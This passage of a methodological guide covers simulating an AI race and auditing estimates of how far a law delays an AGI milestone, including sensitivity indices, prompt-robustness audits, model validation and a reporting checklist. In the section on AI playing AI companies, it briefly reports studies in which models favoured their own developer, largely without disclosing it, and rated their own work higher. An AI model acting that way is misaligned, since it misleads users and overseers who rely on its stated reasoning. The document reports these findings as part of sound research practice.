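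This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew the value of every input except X. Both formulas assume that the inputs vary independently.

The eight conditions are few enough to calculate the indices by hand. If all eight are equally likely, the variance of their average dates is 58.1. The average date is 21.25 months under weak regulation and 31 under strong regulation. The variance of those two numbers is 23.8, and dividing it by 58.1 gives regulation a first-order index of 41%. For the total index, the analyst varies only regulation, holding the number of labs and the rival fixed. With a weak rival, the variance is 64 for either number of labs. With a strong rival, it is 4 for one number of labs and 2.25 for the other. The average of the four variances is 33.6, and dividing it by 58.1 gives a total index of 58%.

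| Input | First-order index | Total index | Average effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 41% | 58% | 9.75 months later |
| Foreign rival | 41% | 58% | 9.75 months earlier |
| Number of labs | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.75 months earlier |

The gap between 41% and 58% is the part of regulation's importance that comes from interactions. The total indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction between regulation and the rival counts towards both. The indices also don't show the direction of an effect. Regulation and the rival have identical scores although one delays the milestone and the other brings it forward, so a report of the indices should include the effects in months.

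These figures leave out luck, which is the variation between seeds. Including it adds a variance of 8², or 64, which is 52% of the new total, and lowers regulation's first-order index from 41% to 19%.

Calculating Sobol indices takes many runs when the inputs vary continuously. A standard method uses N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more, so ten inputs require at least 12,000 runs. That is easy when the simulation follows written rules, but few analysts could afford it with language models unless they calculated the indices from an emulator.

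*'One size does not fit all'* (2020) recommends choosing a method according to the model's purpose. A factorial design directly measures how many months a particular law adds under a few clearly defined conditions. Morris screening can shorten a long list of uncertain parameters, and Sobol indices can show which remaining parameters most need better evidence.

### Wider ranges make inputs look more important

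A Sobol index depends on both the simulator and the input ranges the analyst chose. Suppose the analyst replaces strong regulation with a medium version that causes half the delay in every race. Regulation's first-order index falls from 41% to 30%, while the rival's rises from 41% to 55%. The two inputs were tied, but the rival now ranks clearly higher, although neither the simulator nor the rival has changed.

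The same thing happens in Gan's published race model. Halving the importance of arriving early delays the milestone from 18 months to 29.4, but doubling it brings the milestone forward only to 14.6, because the labs reach the maximum research share. An analyst who tried only lower values would find this parameter more than three times as influential as one who tried only higher values.

People with an interest in the result can exploit this. Saltelli and colleagues note that in disputes over regulation, regulated companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty while regulators tend to understate it. An AI company that wanted a law to look pointless could choose a very wide range for foreign competition, so that the law seemed to explain little of the variation in dates.

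An analyst should therefore report every range and repeat the analysis with different ranges. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated theirs after finding that rules for how the organisation worked mattered more than its numerical parameters. Narrow ranges for those parameters could have produced that result, so they made the ranges almost as wide as possible and ran the model again, and the finding didn't change.

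### When the order changes the explanation

Interactions also make it difficult to say how much of a result each cause explains. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when labs race and 6% when a common rule limits all their research. The gap of 69 percentage points comes from both the *contest* for the commercial prize and what Gan calls the *hazard externality*, in which each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds.

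Gan removed the two forces one after the other, in both orders:

| Removed first | Probability after the first step | Probability after both | Reduction from removing the contest | Contest's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 12% | 6% | 63 points | 91% |
| Hazard externality | 33% | 6% | 27 points | 39% |

The contest therefore explains over 90% of the gap if it is removed first, but less than 40% if it is removed second. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. When labs ignore most of the danger they add, the prize more easily outweighs the danger they still consider. Removing either force also removes the extra risk that the two create together, so that risk counts toward whichever force is removed first.

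Neither order is more correct, so Gan averages the two results, which gives (91% + 39%) / 2 = 65%. Economists call this average a *Shapley value*. With three causes there are six possible orders, and the analyst averages each cause's contribution over all six. The averaged contributions always add up to the whole gap.

Averaging the shares from both orders of removal eliminates the dependence on order, but the result still depends on other assumptions. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

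The shares also depend on which output is measured. Gan's are for the probability of catastrophe, but the same method works for the arrival date. Arrival takes 18 months if labs race and 69 if they coordinate. Removing only the contest raises the racing figure to 55 months. Removing only the hazard externality leads labs to put 3.1% of their compute into research, which implies about 37 months under Gan's arrival formula. Removing the contest therefore accounts for 37 of the 51 months of delay if it is removed first and 32 if it is removed second, or 68% on average. Order matters much more for the probability of catastrophe, because the first 37 months of delay already eliminate most of the risk and leave little for the last 14 to remove.

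Averaging an input's effect over the different orders in which inputs can be changed can also give a figure that applies to no actual situation. In the invented race with three labs, the milestone takes 24 months when regulation and the rival are both weak, and also when both are strong. Strengthening regulation delays the milestone by 16 months if the rival is still weak, but by 4 months if the rival is already strong. The average delay is 10 months, which the rival's average effect exactly cancels. A government that already faces a strong rival should expect the law to add 4 months rather than 10.

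## Testing whether the result depends on the simulator

An analyst can match every seed, run every combination of inputs and still get the wrong delay if the simulator is wrong. Suppose a rule halves research, and the analyst estimates the delay with Gan's equation. Compute might double every five to seven months, and ε, the exponent that sets how quickly returns diminish, might be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If the analyst refits the model for each pair of values so that the baseline still takes 18 months, the delay ranges only from 3.3 to 4.9 months.

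The delays in that narrow range are all far from the 10.7 months measured when the law also slowed the growth of compute, because every run in the sweep assumes that compute grows at the same rate with or without the law. This is a *structural assumption*, a choice about the form of the simulator that stays the same when the inputs change. Other examples are which actors exist, what they can do in a turn and which equation turns compute into capability. To test one of these choices, the analyst has to change it and measure the delay again.

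### A plan for testing the structure

An analyst could work through these tests in order, comparing runs with and without the law each time:

1. Check the code on cases with known answers.
2. Replace the progress model.
3. Replace the decision model.
4. Reword the prompts.
5. Change the language model.
6. Change the length of a turn and the list of actions.
7. Remove any rule that writes the answer in directly.

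Testing starts with the code because a bug would spoil every later comparison. Gan's formula puts arrival at 22.1 months when research halves, so a program that steps through the equation should give almost the same date. A law that lets labs use all their compute for research should cause no delay, and two identical labs should win equally often.

Language models need a similar check, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* put 685 test questions about its race to a small Qwen model. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A simulated lab that can't work out its own position can't respond sensibly to a law that depends on it, so the program should do the arithmetic and give the players the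 results. Similarly, the language-model agents in *SocioVerse2* (2026) reproduced the known behaviour of most of the classic simulations it tried, but did worse on those that needed exact calculation, such as a traffic model in which drivers work out the gap to the next car.

When replacing the progress model, the analyst should refit the new one to the same baseline date. Otherwise the delay caused by the law might change only because the race has become longer or shorter. In the race between Alder and Birch, having AI start helping earlier cut this delay by a third.

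Replacing the decision model can matter even more, since the delay fell to three months when the labs rushed to beat the limit. If language models play the labs, the obvious replacement is a written rule. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) notes that a modeller can inspect a rule's logic but can hardly trace why a language model made a particular choice. If a simple rule reproduces the delay, the analyst can see what causes it, and if not, the analyst can look for the first turn in which the rule and the language model produced different decisions.

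### Rewording the prompts

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of a prompt affects how models play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds, each instructed to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit in its opponent's play, and adapt. The researchers wrote this instruction as ordinary sentences, as a bulleted list and as a small table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models.

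GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when given sentences and in 23.0% when given the list. The table shows how much each layout changed cooperation compared with sentences, in percentage points.

| Layout | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

The wording differed slightly. For example, the list gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the sentences mentioned competitiveness only in passing. But the table contained the same phrase and hardly affected GPT-5.2, so the phrase alone can't explain that model's result. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation by at most 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds significantly affected only GPT-5.2, by about six points.

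Testing a prompt on one player at a time would have given misleading estimates of these effects. Switching from sentences to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four opponents that followed fixed strategies, but by 75 points when it played a copy of itself. Switching to the table changed it by an average of 59 points against the fixed opponents and only one point against the copy. An analyst therefore has to test reworded prompts in the full race.

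In a second experiment, 100 simulated social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation interacted for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues described each user either in bullet points or in prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action in 99.7% of the matched decisions, but directed it at the same person in only 55.1%. With prose descriptions, users interacted more with people who disagreed with them, and the network became less divided by opinion. In a simulated AI race, labs might lobby or share information equally often under two wordings but choose different partners, which could change which blocs form.

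These experiments measured how much agents cooperate, whereas an analyst of regulation wants to know how much a law changes what they do. If rewording the prompt makes labs race harder both with and without the law, some of that effect will cancel when the two cases are compared, but not if behaviour is near a limit. A law that encourages restraint can add at most 1.8 points when players already cooperate 98.2% of the time, but up to 77 when they cooperate 23.0% of the time. The layout of a prompt could therefore determine whether a law appears to work.

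The analyst should run every wording with and without the law. That requires more runs, because checking whether two wordings give different delays means comparing four averages instead of two. With the spread of dates assumed in the previous section, detecting a 3.5-month difference between the two delays would take about 164 runs per condition instead of 82.

### Auditing a claim

Ye and colleagues organise such tests in a scheme called TRAILS, which separates two kinds of change. Representation changes affect only how the simulation is presented, for example the layout of a prompt or the order of its instructions. Design changes alter the simulation itself, including the model, the players' memory and the actions available.

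The researchers also propose an audit card, on which the analyst states the claim, the changes to test and how far the result may move before the claim fails. The analyst fills this in before running the tests and marks which changes represent real-world differences. For example, "the law delays the milestone by at least six months" might hold when American labs are far ahead of Chinese ones but fail when the two are close. The claim would then be limited to races with a large lead. If it held with prose prompts but failed with bullet points, the verdict would be "implementation-sensitive". The other possible verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive".

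The amount of testing should depend on the kind of claim. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in an earlier version published in May, distinguishes exploring what might happen from explaining why it happens and from advising on policy. Policy claims, such as an estimate of how long a law would delay AI, need the most testing because readers may mistake simulated effects for reliable predictions.

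Audits also need repeating. The May paper found almost the same effect of layout on GPT-5.2, 76 points, but its results for the social network were different. In May, showing users ten posts instead of five divided the network more, while making users active more often had no significant effect. In the later paper, with the same model and again 30 runs per condition, more frequent activity clearly divided the network and the number of posts made almost no difference. Its matched seeds may have helped detect the effect of activity, but don't explain why the effect of extra posts disappeared. A single audit with 30 runs can evidently find a large effect like that of layout, but is less reliable for small ones.

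### Turn length, menus and built-in answers

The length of a turn can remove a law's effect entirely. The table shows reruns of the race between Alder and Birch without coin tosses. The labs make the same progress per month in every version, but the program checks the thresholds only at the start of each turn.

| Length of a turn | Milestone without the law | Milestone with the law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
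| 1 month | 18 months | 26 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 18 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | None |

With annual turns, Alder crosses both thresholds during the first year and reaches 100 points by the end of the second, whether or not the law applies. An analyst should keep shortening the turns until the delay stops changing much.

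The list of available actions also shapes the result. In the AI race simulated by Ghiberdic and Zoe L, two of the seven actions expand computing power, and none lets a lab pause or sign an international agreement. A lab that picked two different actions at random each turn would expand computing power in 52% of turns. Before concluding that competition makes labs build more data centres, an analyst should run the simulation with labs that choose at random, to see how much building results from the list alone. The analyst could then repeat the comparison with a pause added to the list.

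Some results follow directly from the simulator's rules. Alder spends more on research when its rival is within 15 points, so close competition speeds up this race by assumption. If the analyst removes the rule and has Alder always spend 80%, the effect disappears. Similarly, all messages between labs in Ghiberdic and Zoe L's simulation are truthful. Games with more communication had more cooperation, but the simulation can't show whether this would still be true if labs could lie. Ghiberdic and Zoe L also suspect that their design may encourage alignment.

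Simulator rules that affect the result can be hard to spot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the program recorded "defect" whenever it couldn't read a model's answer after one retry. Suppose a race simulator similarly treats unreadable answers as decisions to race, and a longer prompt describing a law raises the share of unreadable answers from 2% to 10%. If every lab intends to hold back, the law will still appear to make racing five times as common. *Humans Are More Diverse* avoided this problem by marking a whole race as contaminated after a single unreadable answer.

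### The case for language-model simulation

*Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) describes an epidemic simulation that was more stable than the Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt changed. ChatGPT decided each day whether each of 100 townspeople should stay at home. Changing people's names, or changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it, made no significant difference. In every version, people went out less as infections rose.

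The general response to infections was robust, but its size depended on the prompt. When the prompt told the simulated people that they "learn" about the virus, the share who went out fell by about ten percentage points. When it mentioned that they had enough savings, the share rose by about nine points, although the researchers had expected it to fall. The study had only five runs per version and tested one pair of synonyms, so it may have missed smaller effects. It also used a version of ChatGPT from about 2023.

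*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for the method. Its best evidence is a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 scored 91% on a measure of correlation adjusted for measurement error. Ordinary people scored 84% on the same task, so many of the results were easy to guess. The study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict.

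These findings conflict less than they seem to because the tasks differed. GPT-4 predicted people's average responses, whereas the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma responded to each other over repeated rounds, so one early defection could change the rest of the game. GPT-4 also answered as an outside expert instead of playing a character. The high correlation means that its predictions largely identified which treatments had larger effects, but forecasting the delay a law causes requires an accurate number of months. DeepSeek's cooperation barely changed when its instructions were rewritten as a list, so results also depend on the model.

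Even supporters of language-model simulations see limits that matter for an AI race. Anthis and colleagues think the models are ready for pilot studies and exploring ideas, but count large policy experiments among the hardest uses. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) likewise argues that simulations are most useful for finding patterns and generating hypotheses. *Too Human to Model* (2025) makes a more sceptical case, arguing that language-model agents obscure how individual behaviour produces the overall result. It suggests using them for role-play rather than as replacements for conventional agents.

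Much published work doesn't provide the evidence needed to settle this disagreement. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) says that researchers often present a few selected transcripts as proof of realism and do little to measure how much results vary between runs. The field is also growing too fast for anyone to check all of it. According to *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a search for such simulations on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results from that year alone.

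### When AI plays AI companies

Language models simulating an AI race may have been trained on published scenarios of one, since both *AI 2027* and the later retelling by AI Futures Project are online. If a simulated Chinese lab steals its rival's model, the language model may be reasoning about the situation or repeating a plot from its training data.

An analyst can change the names, countries and dates, or move the same game to another industry, and see whether the delay caused by the law changes. Using several new stories is better than using one, because each may affect play in its own way. The analyst can also stop a race and ask the model what will happen next. If it predicts events that appear in a published scenario but that nothing in the game supports, it is probably drawing on the scenario.

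Relabelling is informative only if the model can follow the game. One test for *Humans Are More Diverse* replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six versions of the story produced different play from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the rules were the same. The model had updated the state of the race correctly in only 12.5% of test questions, so its failure to follow the game is at least as likely to explain these results as the stories' meaning.

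A model may also favour its own developer. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match either "GPT" or "Gemini" with good and bad words. It favoured GPT in 53% of matches, close to chance, when given no information about its identity, 94% when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Telling a model to play a particular lab might therefore bias it towards that lab, whoever made the model.

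Bias can also appear without such a prompt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 rated an AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. It mostly did not disclose this influence, so reading a simulated lab's reasoning may not reveal the bias. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

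Swapping models between labs would help reveal this bias too. With four models and four labs, four arrangements are enough for each model to play each lab once.

Language models that judge the race should see neutral labels, such as "Lab 1". Evidence is mixed on whether models favour work labelled as their own. Betley and colleagues found that Claude's coding agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to answers labelled as GPT-4o's, although the same model had written them all. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no average change across 108 comparisons when four models judged cybersecurity plans that carried their own names. Neutral labels take almost no effort to add, so an analyst can use them before researchers resolve the question.

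Finally, the players may behave too much alike. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which players request between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for requesting exactly one less than their opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. If the simulated labs all make the same choices, it is less likely that one of them will be unusually fast, so the simulator may underestimate how much adding labs brings the milestone forward.

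Using a different model for each lab may add variety, but the models might still behave similarly. A better check is to replace some labs with written rules that range from very cautious to reckless. If the delay caused by the law then changes a lot, the original result depended on the labs being similar.

### Checking a simulator before the milestone arrives

Analysts can test parts of the simulator, even though nobody can yet compare a simulated milestone date with the real one. One way is to replay a recent episode that the language model couldn't have read about. For example, an analyst could take a model whose training data ends before September 2026, describe the industry as it stood that summer, and ask which companies would sign the White House Accord. The model must not have internet access, and the list should include companies that didn't sign, because otherwise a model that predicted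 every company would sign would get a perfect score. The model should also predict more accurately than a simple rule, such as assuming that every company repeats its last decision.

An analyst who already knows the outcome might still reveal it through the details they choose to include in the prompt. Predicting future events avoids this problem. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so an analyst could publish predictions now about how each lab will respond. Anthis and colleagues recommend registering predictions in advance, preferably alongside those of human experts, but had not yet seen anyone do it for such simulations.

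Predictions of progress during the race can also distinguish simulators that agree on when it ends. For example, a lab in Gan's 18-month race would be past the halfway mark after a year only if AI was not speeding up its research. Checking the lab's progress then would improve estimates of how much a rule that starts partway through the race delays the milestone.

Comparing the simulator with human players tests the decision model. Anthis and colleagues suggest using people to check individual parts of a simulation that is too large to test as a whole. Former executives could choose how much compute to spend on research in several situations, with and without a law. The most useful test is whether the law changes their choices as much as it changes the language model's.

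A simulator could pass all these tests and still be wrong about the delay. For example, Gan's equation could be written so that a strict law slows the growth of compute, or so that it doesn't. The two versions give very different delays, but they produce exactly the same history until a government passes such a law, so the record of the race so far can't show which is right. To choose between them, an analyst would need evidence from outside the race, such as how investors responded when governments restricted other fast-growing industries.

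## Deciding what the results justify and how to report them

Even a simulator that passes every test may not support the claim its builder most wants to make. Suppose that strong regulation, in the invented experiment with eight combinations of regulation, labs and a foreign rival, meant a 5% limit on research. It delayed AGI by 16 months when the rival was weak but by only three or four when the rival was strong. The claim "strict regulation delays AGI by 16 months" would omit that the rival was weak, what the law required, how AGI was defined and that the result came from a simulation.

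### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The table runs from the weakest claim an analyst could make to the strongest.

| Claim | How the sentence should read | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is possible | "Under our stated assumptions, the limit can delay the milestone by 16 months." | One matched comparison, free of bugs |
| The input has a direction | "In our simulator, the limit delayed the milestone in all four combinations of labs and rival." | Enough matched runs in every combination |
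| One input matters more than another | "Over the ranges we tested, the limit moved the milestone more than doubling the number of labs did." | A sweep that varies the inputs together, with outside reasons for the ranges |
| The direction holds across models | "The limit delayed the milestone in all four simulators we tried." | Simulators that don't share the assumption behind the delay |
| The size holds in the world | "The limit would delay AGI by about 16 months." | A record of what similar rules did, compared with what the simulator predicted |

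The invented experiment supports the first three sentences. Supporting the fourth would require results from more simulators. Nobody has the evidence for the last, because no government has yet imposed such a limit.

Even the weakest claim can be useful. Bankes (1992) points out in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* that a single plausible model can serve as an existence proof and refute a mistaken common-sense argument. For example, labs in Gan's model responded to a rule making them spend more on safety by speeding up. Real labs might not do that, but anyone who argues that such a rule can only slow AI down now has to explain why real labs wouldn't speed up.

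### From the simulated date to the real one

To get from "the simulated date moved" to "the law would move the real date by about as much", an analyst needs all of these premises:

1. The law caused the simulated shift, rather than luck or a bug.
2. The simulated law matches the one the government would pass and enforce.
3. The simulator includes every actor and process through which the law could greatly affect the date.
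4. The simulated actors' responses rest on evidence about real labs and governments, not just on the builder's choices.
5. Real actors would still behave that way once the law existed.
6. The progress model converts their decisions into the right number of months.

Matched seeds and code checks can establish that the law caused the simulated shift. The other premises are about the world, so more runs don't help establish them. If an analyst is 80% confident in each of the six, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six hold is 26%. The predicted delay might still be right, but the simulation would provide little reason to believe it.

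Simulations often go wrong by leaving out actors, which can bias the estimated delay in either direction. Leaving out a Chinese lab makes an American law look more effective than it is, while leaving out investors, who might buy fewer chips under a strict law, makes it look less effective.

The argument also fails when the builder has written the result into the model's assumptions, as Gan did with the racing labs' research share. One way to catch this is to check whether any permitted setting could have produced the opposite result. If no run could have shown the law speeding AI up, the finding that it never did follows from the model's rules and is not evidence about the AI race.

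### Behaviour that changes with the law

Even rules based on good evidence can fail once a policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). At the time, large statistical models of the economy forecast the next few quarters well, and economists also used them to compare long-term policies, such as accepting higher inflation in exchange for more output and jobs. Lucas argued that the models' success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that they could compare such policies.

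In his example, a business sees the price of its own product before it learns about prices in general. If prices rise unexpectedly, it partly mistakes the rise for stronger demand and produces more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above its trend. An economist who looks at many such years will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government tries to use this trade-off by keeping inflation at 4%, businesses come to expect 4%, and output returns to its trend despite the higher inflation.

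A rule fitted to the labs' spending in 2025 and 2026 has the same weakness, because the labs faced no limit on research in those years. It might predict their spending in early 2027 very well and still be wrong about what they would do under a limit. Some other parts of a simulator should be more reliable. Lucas expected responses that depend on technology and tastes to be fairly stable, and a law probably wouldn't change how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. But it could easily change how much labs spend on research, what they publish and where they build data centres.

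As a remedy, Lucas proposed modeling policies as rules that people understand and can plan around. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. An analyst should therefore tell the simulated labs about the law, including its start date and the conditions for lifting it, and let them respond.

No decision model perfectly predicts how labs would respond to a new law. A fixed written rule doesn't respond to the announcement, an equilibrium model relies on payoffs that the law might change, and a language model was trained on text written before any such law existed. The critique that behaviour changes with policy doesn't establish how large the change will be. An analyst can at least report the delay twice, once with the old behaviour and once with the strongest response that seems plausible.

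### What a match with the past can show

Modellers often defend a simulator by showing that it reproduces history. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) examined this defence for models of groundwater and nuclear waste storage. They argue that nobody can verify (prove true) a model of an *open system*, where some relevant conditions are uncertain or missing from the model.

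They illustrate this with a promise to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding the author at home with the paper doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, data that match a model's output don't prove the model, because a different model might give the same output, or two errors might cancel. Gan's equation, for example, gave the same 18-month race with three rates of compute growth, but a different delay with each.

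Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models' forecasts after the forecast dates had passed. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases, the modellers had fitted them to records too short to show how much conditions could vary. Models of the AI race have the same problem, since METR's assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic dates only from October 2026.

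Taken strictly, the argument applies to all of science, including the theories astronomers use to predict eclipses. Oreskes and colleagues accept this and say that no scientific hypothesis is ever certain. No simulator can be proven correct, but we can still tell good ones from bad ones by their degree of confirmation, which grows with the number and variety of checks they pass. For Oreskes and colleagues, a model's main value is to guide further study, especially by showing where better data would help most.

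### Exploring many assumptions instead of predicting

Bankes, who worked at the research institute RAND, made a more practical distinction based on whether a model can be checked by experiment. Computer models of wind tunnels predict well because engineers can check them this way. For most policy questions, nobody can run the experiment, and Bankes thinks analysts get into trouble by building models as if they could. In his fictional example, military planners put everything they know into one combat simulation. It grows to several million lines of code and takes so long to set up that they can run only a few cases. Eventually it becomes too unwieldy to use, and the planners immediately start work on its successor.

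His alternative is *exploratory modelling*, which Bankes (1993) defines in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* as using computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems. Each run supports a statement of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". The analyst builds several small models, each for a particular question, and adds detail only where it could change the answer. The final product is an argument that people can inspect, and the runs supply some of its steps.

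In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe a method for making decisions under *deep uncertainty*, when people don't know or can't agree on which model is right, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. All three conditions apply to the AI race. The method looks for a *robust* policy, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely future.

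Here is an invented example. The scores, from 0 to 100, show how satisfied a government would be with the outcome.

| Policy | Rival far behind | Rival close | Rival close, but only by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on research | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Fixed limit | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Limit that loosens if the rival gets close | 80 | 55 | 65 |

Suppose the government thinks there is an 80% chance that the rival is far behind and a 10% chance of each of the other two cases. The fixed limit then has the highest average score, 81 against 76 for the flexible one. But if the rival is close without copying, the fixed limit scores 40 points less than the best policy for that case, a gap called *regret*. The flexible limit is not the best choice in any of the three cases, but its regret is never more than 10 points.

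Lempert and colleagues reached a similar kind of policy in their demonstration on sustainable development over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy they tried was robust. The most promising one set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy each year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. It did well across a wide range of futures by four standards of what makes a future desirable. RAND experts then invented surprises, which the team added to the simulations to see where the policy would fail.

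The analyst still chooses the futures and the scores, and may overlook a future in which a policy fails or reject a good policy because it fails in an absurd one. The Lucas critique also applies, because a policy can change how labs behave. If a limit loosens when a foreign rival gets close, labs have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress, so the analyst should simulate that exaggeration too.

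### When several simulators agree

Agreement among several simulators might be reliable even if no single simulator is. The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for this in 1966, when he suggested studying a problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) explain that this is attractive because modellers could draw true conclusions from models that are all inaccurate.

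Agreement between simulators is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five simulators agree that a law delays AI, and each has an 80% chance of getting the direction right. If their errors are independent and the analyst began with no opinion, the odds that they are right are about 1,000 to 1. If all five use the same progress model, and any error comes from that model, they are all right or all wrong, and the odds are only 4 to 1. An analyst who combines Gan's equation with written rules, game theory and language models is using three decision models but only one progress model.

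Philosophers disagree about whether agreement among models can confirm a result. Harris lists Michael Weisberg among those who think it can, and Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober among those who don't. On Weisberg's account, the analyst first identifies what the agreeing models have in common and then states the result as a conditional. For the AI race, it might be "if progress depends on research compute, and labs can't replace that compute with anything else, a limit on research delays the milestone". Agreement among models supports this conditional, but only evidence about real labs can show whether they could find a replacement.

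Climate models raise the same issue, even though scientists have tested them far more thoroughly than any simulation of an AI race. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) considered several arguments for trusting a prediction about the future climate because today's models agree on it. None of them showed that such a prediction is likely to be true, or even that the agreement should make scientists much more confident in it. The predictions may still be right, and scientists may have other evidence for them.

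Dethier describes this as the apparent consensus, but blames relying on agreement between models rather than the models themselves, and expects other ways of using them to be more informative. For an AI race, one such way is to examine where simulators disagree. If one gives a delay of four months and another gives fifteen, an analyst can find the assumption responsible by swapping their parts one at a time until the results match.

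### What a decision-maker can still use

A government may be able to decide on the 5% research limit without knowing the arrival date. Suppose it would adopt the limit only if doing so delayed the first arrival anywhere by at least six months. In Gan's race, an American lab takes 18 months without the limit, so a Chinese lab would have to take at least 24. The table shows the most compute the Chinese lab could have, as a share of the American lab's, with the delay still at least six months. These figures are for a Chinese lab that spends half its compute on research and copies nothing.

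| Chinese lab's lag | Compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 45% | 60% |
| 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| 8 months | 57% | 85% |

The limit meets the government's condition in all six cases if the Chinese lab has less than 45% of the American lab's compute, and fails in all six if the Chinese lab has more than 85%. These thresholds are no more reliable than Gan's equation, but they are easier to use than a projected date because a government can try to estimate a rival's chips today.

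The table also helps a government decide what to study first. If the Chinese lab has 58% of the American lab's compute, its lag doesn't affect whether the limit succeeds within this range. The limit fails if compute doubles every six months and succeeds if it doubles every twelve, so better data on compute growth would be more useful than better intelligence about the lag.

### Planners who explored a simulation

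*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of exploration with real planners, though not on AI. The system grew out of the work with a university's emergency planners described earlier, and it simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony. A language model sets each person's destination and their reason for going there, but only when that person's situation changes. Ordinary code handles the movement. Users can move exits, police or obstacles during a run, ask simulated people to explain themselves, and return to an earlier moment to try something else.

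Five planners from the university took part. Each followed a guided tornado exercise for 30 minutes and then spent 45 minutes alone planning for an active shooter. Three of them later worked on the shooter scenario together for 40 minutes. In their individual sessions, the planners created 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them.

The most valuable discovery came when one planner noticed that simulated people who needed a ramp were crossing the entire stadium because only one exit was accessible. The team had not raised this problem in its tabletop exercises. The planners could act on it without trusting the simulated crowd, since they could check the exits themselves.

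The simulation also had faults. Simulated people fleeing the shooter gathered in orderly groups, and a planner who questioned them found that they were trying to agree before moving. Another planner thought their answers were too similar. The planners caught these faults because they knew how real crowds behave. Nobody has comparable experience of a race to automate AI research, so similar faults in a simulated lab would be harder to notice.

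The study had no comparison group, and three of the five planners had helped with the design research, so it can't show that *WhatIf* works better than an ordinary meeting. Li and colleagues say the system isn't meant to produce calibrated forecasts or final recommendations. Officials could likewise use a simulated AI race without treating its results as either. For example, if labs in one run rushed to finish before a limit took effect, officials could check how much notice their draft law gives, even if they doubted that real labs would move as fast.

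### A one-page reporting checklist

An analyst who publishes a simulated delay should report:

1. the main claim in one sentence, worded no more strongly than the evidence allows
2. the milestone, whose AI counts, and how many runs never reached it
3. the law's exact limit, start date and notice period, whom it binds, and how much cheating the simulator allows
4. the baseline, and the date of the data behind it
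5. the range of every input, the reason for it, and any values fitted to produce the baseline
6. the progress model and the decision model, with the versions and full prompts of any language models
7. the number of runs in each condition, and how the analyst matched their random draws
8. the delay in months, with its uncertainty, given separately wherever it depends on another input
9. the actors and responses left out, and the direction in which each would probably change the delay
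10. the results of any robustness audit, including the tests that the claim failed
11. which comparisons the analyst planned in advance
12. where to find the code, seeds and transcripts

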